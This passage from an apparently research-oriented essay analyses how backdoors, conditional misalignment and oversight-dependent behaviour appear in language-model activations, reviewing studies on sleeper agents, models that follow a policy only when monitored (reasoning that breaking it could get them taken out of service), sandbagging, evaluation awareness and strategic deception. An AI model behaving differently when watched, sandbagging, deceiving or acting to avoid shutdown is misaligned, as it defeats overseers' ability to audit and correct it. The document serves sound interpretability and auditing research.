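Damage to the model is a plausible explanation, though. The logit lens works only if activations keep roughly the form that the output matrix can decode. Training that disrupts this form could make the quirk unreadable, along with much else. A model close to its original would then be easier to read on its own but harder to distinguish from the original.

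The relation also varied with the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace looked for tokens related to the bias in the medical models, using a version of the logit lens that corrects for the effect of later layers. Among models with a racial bias, these tokens showed up more in those with higher medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, they showed up less in those with better conversational ability (−0.40).

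Correlations like these can mislead. In a separate collection of 80 models with hidden rules for deciding whether to buy a car, the complexity of the rule explained why more capable models seemed easier to audit. Simple rules are easier to guess, and they damage a model's capabilities less when it learns them. The same pattern appeared even for an agent that saw only ten of a model's decisions and had no other information about the model.

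### The same behaviour with less training left in the weights

Wang, Bau and Wallace also tried a simple way to bring a model organism closer to its original. They averaged the two sets of weights:

W = (1−q) W_original + q W_trained

Setting q = 1 gives the trained model, and q = 0 gives the original. In one medical model with an age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 did not weaken the bias. The model still gave the biased answer to about three-quarters of the triggered questions, and the bias fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 and lower.

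This is evidence about how long Δ needs to be. To a first approximation, the shift that fine-tuning adds to the activations is proportional to q. At q = 0.8, the shift would be a fifth shorter than at q = 1 and would add 36% less variance, with no loss of behaviour. This fits the theoretical argument that training on consistent labels keeps widening the margin after the behaviour is already reliable. The researchers did not measure activations on triggered and untriggered prompts. Doing so at several values of q would take little compute and would show how much of Δ the behaviour needs.

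### Damaged model organisms

Arcadia Alignment's informal note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) criticises model organisms more broadly. The team tested three public collections and found that many of the models had deteriorated in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. Most kept their MMLU scores but followed instructions less well, and almost all had less consistent preferences than the models they came from.

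Some models also repeated their training data without being asked. Several models in AuditBench, a collection for testing audits, were trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from these models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. The team checked 300 of those completions and judged 41% unrelated to the prompt. About half of the unrelated completions also described the model's hidden quirk as if it were an established fact.

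Commenters disputed how serious the damage was. One of AuditBench's developers said the team had trained its models without reasoning, in a special format, which probably explained the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment had observed in one of them. Another commenter considered most of the evidence weak, since training a model to be poetic or humorous should make it worse at following precise instructions, but agreed that the quirks were too obvious for a demanding test of auditing methods.

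The leaked text looks like the behavioural counterpart of δ, with the model bringing up a theme in response to unrelated prompts. A third commenter reported similar leaks in many other public model organisms, including backdoored ones. If a backdoored model leaks its training data, an auditor may find the backdoor without the trigger, even if the trigger direction is not dominant.

Damage from fine-tuning could also make a trigger look more dominant than it would in an undamaged model. If fine-tuning makes activations on different questions more alike, the trigger's share of the variance rises even when Δ stays the same length. Anthropic's control with the base model does not show how much sleeper-agent training changed the variation between questions. Measuring that variation before and after training would show whether the trigger stood out because its own signal was strong or because the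 variation between questions had shrunk.

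## Behaviour learned without labelled triggers

In all of these experiments, someone chose training examples to produce a particular behaviour. No one would have chosen examples to produce a disposition that arose by accident. People often say a model would learn such a disposition gradually, unlike a sleeper agent's sharp rule. "Gradual" can refer to at least five differences from Anthropic's training, and only some of them should shorten Δ, the average gap between triggered and untriggered activations.

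### What "gradual" can mean

The most familiar difference is label noise. In the earlier example with 60/40 labels, noise limits the change in log-odds to about 0.81, compared with about 9.2 when the probability goes from 1% to 99%.

Examples of the behaviour may also be rare, but this has only a modest effect on Δ. With crisp labels, log-odds grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so a tenth as many triggered examples might bring the probability of defection to 0.99 instead of 0.999. If the probability on untriggered prompts stays at 0.001, the total change in log-odds falls from 13.8 to 11.5, and Δ becomes about 17% shorter.

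Slow learning should make almost no difference by itself. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leads to nearly the same weights, so a model could take months to acquire a disposition and still end up with a large shift.

Whether the model has to infer the condition matters more. Anthropic's prompts gave the year as either 2023 or 2024, whereas evidence that nobody is checking varies in strength. Suppose activations move along Δ in proportion to that strength, which is uniformly distributed from none to conclusive. The variance along Δ is then |Δ|²/12, a third of the |Δ|²/4 that a balanced binary trigger adds. Different cues may also push activations in different directions. If four equally common cues caused perpendicular shifts of equal length, the average shift would be half as long as each one.

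The remaining difference is training by reward. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Take a choice between two behaviours. Let P be the probability of the first and ρ the extra reward it earns on average. Each step then moves the log-odds in proportion to

ρP(1−P)

Imitating examples of the first behaviour would instead move them in proportion to 1−P. When P is 0.01 and ρ is 1, the update from reward is 100 times smaller, because the model rarely produces the behaviour. But the update never changes sign. If one behaviour earns the reward 60% of the time and the other 40%, RL keeps raising the probability of the first until the model is nearly certain to choose it. Noisy rewards, unlike noisy labels, therefore don't set a finite target.

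Many developers add a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits how far the log-odds can shift. With a penalty of strength β, they settle at ρ/β above their starting value, where ρ is the difference in expected reward between the two behaviours. Suppose one behaviour is rewarded 60% of the time with the trigger and 40% without it, and the other behaviour has the opposite rates. Then ρ is 0.2 with the trigger and −0.2 without it, so the trigger changes the log-odds by 0.4/β. A β of 0.5 gives a change of 0.8, almost the same as imitating noisy labels, while a β of 0.05 gives 8, which is close to the effect of clean labels. The penalty can therefore affect the strength of the supervision more than the noise does.

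### Conditions that a model picks up from its data

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the emergent misalignment described earlier often survives when developers dilute the harmful data with ordinary data. It seems to disappear because it then shows up only in contexts that resemble the harmful data.

GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make a quick buck. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

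No training example showed misbehaviour outside a recipe, so the model extended the condition by itself. But within the training data, the presence of fish fully determined whether a recipe was poisonous. In a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, the format likewise separated the bad examples from the good ones. GPT-4o trained on this mixture was misaligned in less than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions, but in 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Separate datasets for code and conversation can thus act like labelled triggers without anyone intending it.

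In a further experiment, every example of insecure code came with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so the data had no contrasting examples of how to behave without it. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the prompt account for the bad behaviour. It suppressed misalignment in ordinary conversation, but the model still gave misaligned answers under the training prompt and even under harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

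The conditions that models learned this way could depend more on wording than on meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that instruction, the trained models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of its words with the training prompt but means the opposite. A condition based on wording is easier to compute than one based on meaning, so, judging by the results on small networks, it should leave a stronger trace.

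The shift in activations could be large even though most of the rates are low. A measured rate of zero could reflect a true rate of 0.1% or 0.001%. Going from 0.1% to 8.7% takes a change in log-odds of about 4.6, and starting from 0.001% takes about 9.2, the same as going from 1% to 99%. Dubiński and colleagues measured behaviour but not activations, so the length of Δ in these models is unknown.

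RL trains a model on its own text, so fine-tuning resembles RL more closely when the model has written the training examples itself. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers that it had written, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned under the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Training on its own text did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way. Across a wider range of sources, though, conditional misalignment was higher when the model assigned the training text a lower probability. The one-layer calculation predicts this, since a model's error signal is small on text to which it already assigns a high probability. Each example in RL should therefore lengthen Δ by less.

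Dubiński and colleagues also describe a case from RL, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic of models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward. Safety training removed the resulting misalignment in tests resembling ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Behaviour that depends on oversight

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) came closer to their aim of training a model to follow a rule only when someone is watching, without ever showing it an example of this behaviour.

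Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, was first fine-tuned on 11,298 synthetic documents. These promoted helping as many people as possible over time, treating rules as means to an end, and judging risks by evidence instead of worst cases. Supervised training on 718 episodes of agentic work then reinforced these traits. In 100 of the episodes, the model learned to recognise signs of monitoring, but the correct action was the same whether or not it was being monitored.

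The RL stage lasted only 20 steps and rewarded both good work and obedience to a company policy that made the model less helpful. Every episode was monitored, as stated in a file in the model's working directory, so a model that always complied would earn the same reward as one that complied only when monitored. The researchers measured the oversight flip, the rate of compliance with monitoring minus the rate without it.

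| Environment | What the policy required | Flip before RL | Flip after RL | Monitored episodes with strategic reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | Push the paid plan on users who need only the free one | 0.10 | 0.95 | 11% → 99–100% |
| Typecheck | Skip code checks for users on the free tier | 0.01 | 0.61 | 2% → 97–99% |
| Sandbag | Withhold or reroute answers on biology and cybersecurity | 0.18 | 0.43 | 26% → 92–99% |

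The figures for flips after RL are averages over four runs, and individual runs varied widely. In its reasoning, the model typically noted that a reviewer was watching and that breaking the policy could get it taken out of service, which would leave future users without help.

The one-layer calculation would not have predicted this. Let c be the part of the input that all episodes share and t the difference made by the monitoring cue, orthogonal to c. Updates from monitored episodes alone add up to η n e(c + t)ᵀ. This shifts the output on unmonitored episodes by η n |c|² e and on monitored ones by a further η n |t|² e. If c is much longer than t, the model should learn to comply in both kinds of episode. After the same RL, a control model without the implanted traits mostly behaved this way, showing no dependence on oversight in two of the three environments. The implanted traits therefore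 determined how the model generalised, and RL amplified the result.

The learned condition was also less shallow than those in the inoculation experiments. The sales and typecheck models still responded to the same information when it appeared in a log file, under other field names or as a plain sentence in the system prompt. Without any information about monitoring, the Kimi models broke the policy a little over half the time. This rate fell between the two extremes, as one would expect from a condition that comes in degrees.

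The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers worded each environment to favour this kind of reasoning, and because the flip shrank with more training in some runs of two environments. They measured only behaviour and written reasoning, and plan to use activation probes in future work. The experiment therefore shows that reward can make behaviour depend more sharply on an unlabelled condition, but not how clearly the model's activations represent that condition.

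### A condition the model has to infer

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) read model activations in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, without stating this judgement in its reasoning. The prompts contained no trigger phrase, so the model had to infer whether it was being tested.

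The supervision was still clear. The model was first trained on about 164,000 synthetic documents that described the rule, then with SFT and DPO on filtered transcripts. The researchers kept benchmark questions where the model had used the symbol and ordinary user conversations where it had not. They also made a second version of each preference pair, in which the rejected answer got the symbol wrong. This resembles Anthropic's training, except that the trigger was the source of the prompt rather than the year.

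The model learned a narrower condition than "this is a test". It produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5.0% of those from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The symbol generally appeared where the original model would have flagged a question as exam-like, but not where it would have flagged the user's motives as suspicious. On one benchmark, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

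Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built ten linear probes on the original model, and the best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. Two other kinds of readout reached 0.717 and 0.632. These results are far below the 99.3% of Anthropic's yes/no probe, which also used no examples of the trigger.

The condition may still have a linear representation despite the low scores. All the readouts came from the original model, so they tested whether its representation of an evaluation matched whatever the trained model used. A direct test would average the trained model's activations separately on prompts with and without the symbol, then use the difference between the averages as a readout on new prompts. The low scores are at most weak evidence against a gap as large as the sleeper agent's.

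One of the weakest probes also influenced the behaviour. It came from 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The table shows how well this direction predicted the symbol just before the model began to reason, and what happened when the researchers pushed activations along it.

| Dataset | AUROC | Normal rate of symbol | Pushed towards evaluation | Pushed towards deployment |
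|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| BBH | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

On the first three datasets, the direction predicted the symbol no better than chance, but steering along it changed the symbol's frequency several-fold. On BBH, where the first word reveals the answer, the direction predicted the symbol well, but steering towards evaluation made no difference. Natural variation in the model's judgement apparently lies along other directions. An auditor who ranked directions by how well they separate prompts would therefore overlook one that controls the behaviour.

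### Deception that nobody trained in

Deception can also arise from the situation in the prompt, without special training. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in scenarios where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They trained each probe on one of two simpler datasets. The first contains contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the second contains responses to short role-playing scenarios.

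The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Anthropic's probe caught 89% at the same false-positive rate, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Anthropic scored prompts before the model had answered, whereas this probe was applied to responses that already contained the deceptive text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

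Good linear separation clearly doesn't require a sharply labelled trigger. But the result is little evidence of dominance, because the researchers learned the direction from labelled examples of honesty and deception, and such a direction could separate the two well while accounting for little of the variance. In a space of 1,000 dimensions with unit variance, an AUROC of 0.96 requires a gap of only 2.5 standard deviations. In a balanced set, a Δ of that length accounts for 0.15% of the variance, and one long enough for an AUROC of 0.999 accounts for about 0.5%, compared with the rough estimate of 12% for the sleeper agent.

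*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) proposes instead that natural deception produces complex geometric patterns that simple linear probes cannot detect. Manson tested Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b on five versions of a conversation in which the assistant's earlier "thoughts" ranged from honest to malicious. For each response, Manson added up how far and how sharply the activations moved from one layer to the next, and called the total the semantic surface area. Three other language models labelled the responses by how open and how evasive they were.

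Surface area differed between the labelled groups in many of the comparisons. In LLaMA3.2-3b, for example, open responses to the honest version averaged 2,490 and the least open ones 1,418. But Manson never ran a linear probe on these activations, so the claim that one would fail is untested. Groups that differ in surface area can also be linearly separable.

The labels are also a weak point. Chance-corrected agreement among the three labelling models was only 0.31 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. When all three agreed on how to label a Gemma3-1b response to the honest version, the label was "evasive" 95% of the time, so the intended contrast between honesty and deception hardly appeared. "Gradual" here refers to a conversation that builds up over several turns. The study trained neither model, so it cannot show what a gradually learned disposition looks like.

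### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

If training on rewards changes a model less than training on target texts does, a disposition learned from rewards might also leave a weaker trace in the model. Several studies have compared the two kinds of training, mostly on mathematics and programming.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on such tasks and then tested 15 unrelated aspects of their behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and agreeing too readily with users. SFT changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points and RL by 1.5. Inside the models, SFT weakened the separation between aligned and misaligned behaviour, while RL preserved it. A KL penalty brought SFT closer to RL, which suggests that some of the difference comes from staying near the original model rather than from the reward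 itself. If RL also leaves a model's representation of deception intact, a probe built from ordinary examples of deception should still work afterwards.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) look most closely at RL's own effects in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points during RL on mathematics, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was concentrated near the output. The largest change in a feature's average activity was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

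The strengthened features mainly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Adding their directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% that RL achieved. Format changed first, and about 86% of the total strengthening occurred within 50 training steps. RL therefore changed the model smoothly but quickly, and along few directions.

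The changes may have appeared in late layers because the task was correct formatting, which concerns the next few tokens. A disposition that depends on judging the whole situation would need earlier layers, as the sleeper agent's did. Du and colleagues also compared average activity before and after training, which would almost completely hide a change that occurs only in rare situations.

Other comparisons give less uniform results. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises work in which RL preserved the spectral structure of the weight matrices better than SFT did. But in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that RL methods that score newly generated answers during training made activations systematically stronger and more varied,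 while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects. The faint traces left by quirks mixed into DPO post-training may therefore be weak evidence about other kinds of RL.

Some of these comparisons also don't isolate the effect of reward. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model starts from the SFT model, so it carries the effects of both. A small overall change in the weights can also produce a long Δ, because a rank-one update that responds only to the trigger can be small compared with the whole matrix and still shift the matrix's output in the same direction for every triggered prompt.

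### How large the trace could be

The best argument for expecting a trace comparable to the sleeper agent's is that reward training can make behaviour differ sharply between conditions. In the typecheck models that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tested with different cues, compliance was 5% without monitoring and at least 97% with it. The gap in log-odds is at least 6.4, which is 70% of the gap between 1% and 99%. If the sleeper agent's estimated share of 12% corresponds to the full gap, and if later layers respond equally strongly in both models, then with a gap of 6.4 the condition would still account for about 6% of the variance in a balanced set. This would put it among the top few principal components in most layers.

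Existing features could make such a trace easier to recognise. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and others that found "misaligned persona" features that control emergent misalignment. The training data was narrowly harmful and did not include the broader misbehaviour.

The strongest counterargument starts from the same 12% share. Noisy labels or a strong KL penalty might leave a log-odds gap of only 0.8, which would reduce the share to about 0.1%. If the model also had to infer the condition from evidence that varies evenly in strength, the share would fall to about 0.03%. An auditor with labelled examples might still find the direction, but PCA would be very unlikely to reveal it. A shift this small is at least consistent with the finding, raised in the discussion of Anthropic's note, that probes did no better than guessing on deception that arose unintentionally from human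 feedback.

Written reasoning could weaken the trace even when the behaviour is decisive. Anthropic's main sleeper agent wrote its code without a scratchpad, so any decision made before the answer had to be in its activations. A model that reasons first can work out in writing what to do, then read the conclusion back when it acts. The gap of 6.4 would then have to exist only when the model acts, and part of it would come from differences in the reasoning it had just written. At the end of the prompt, where Anthropic took its measurements, the difference in activations might reflect little more than whether a file mentions a reviewer.
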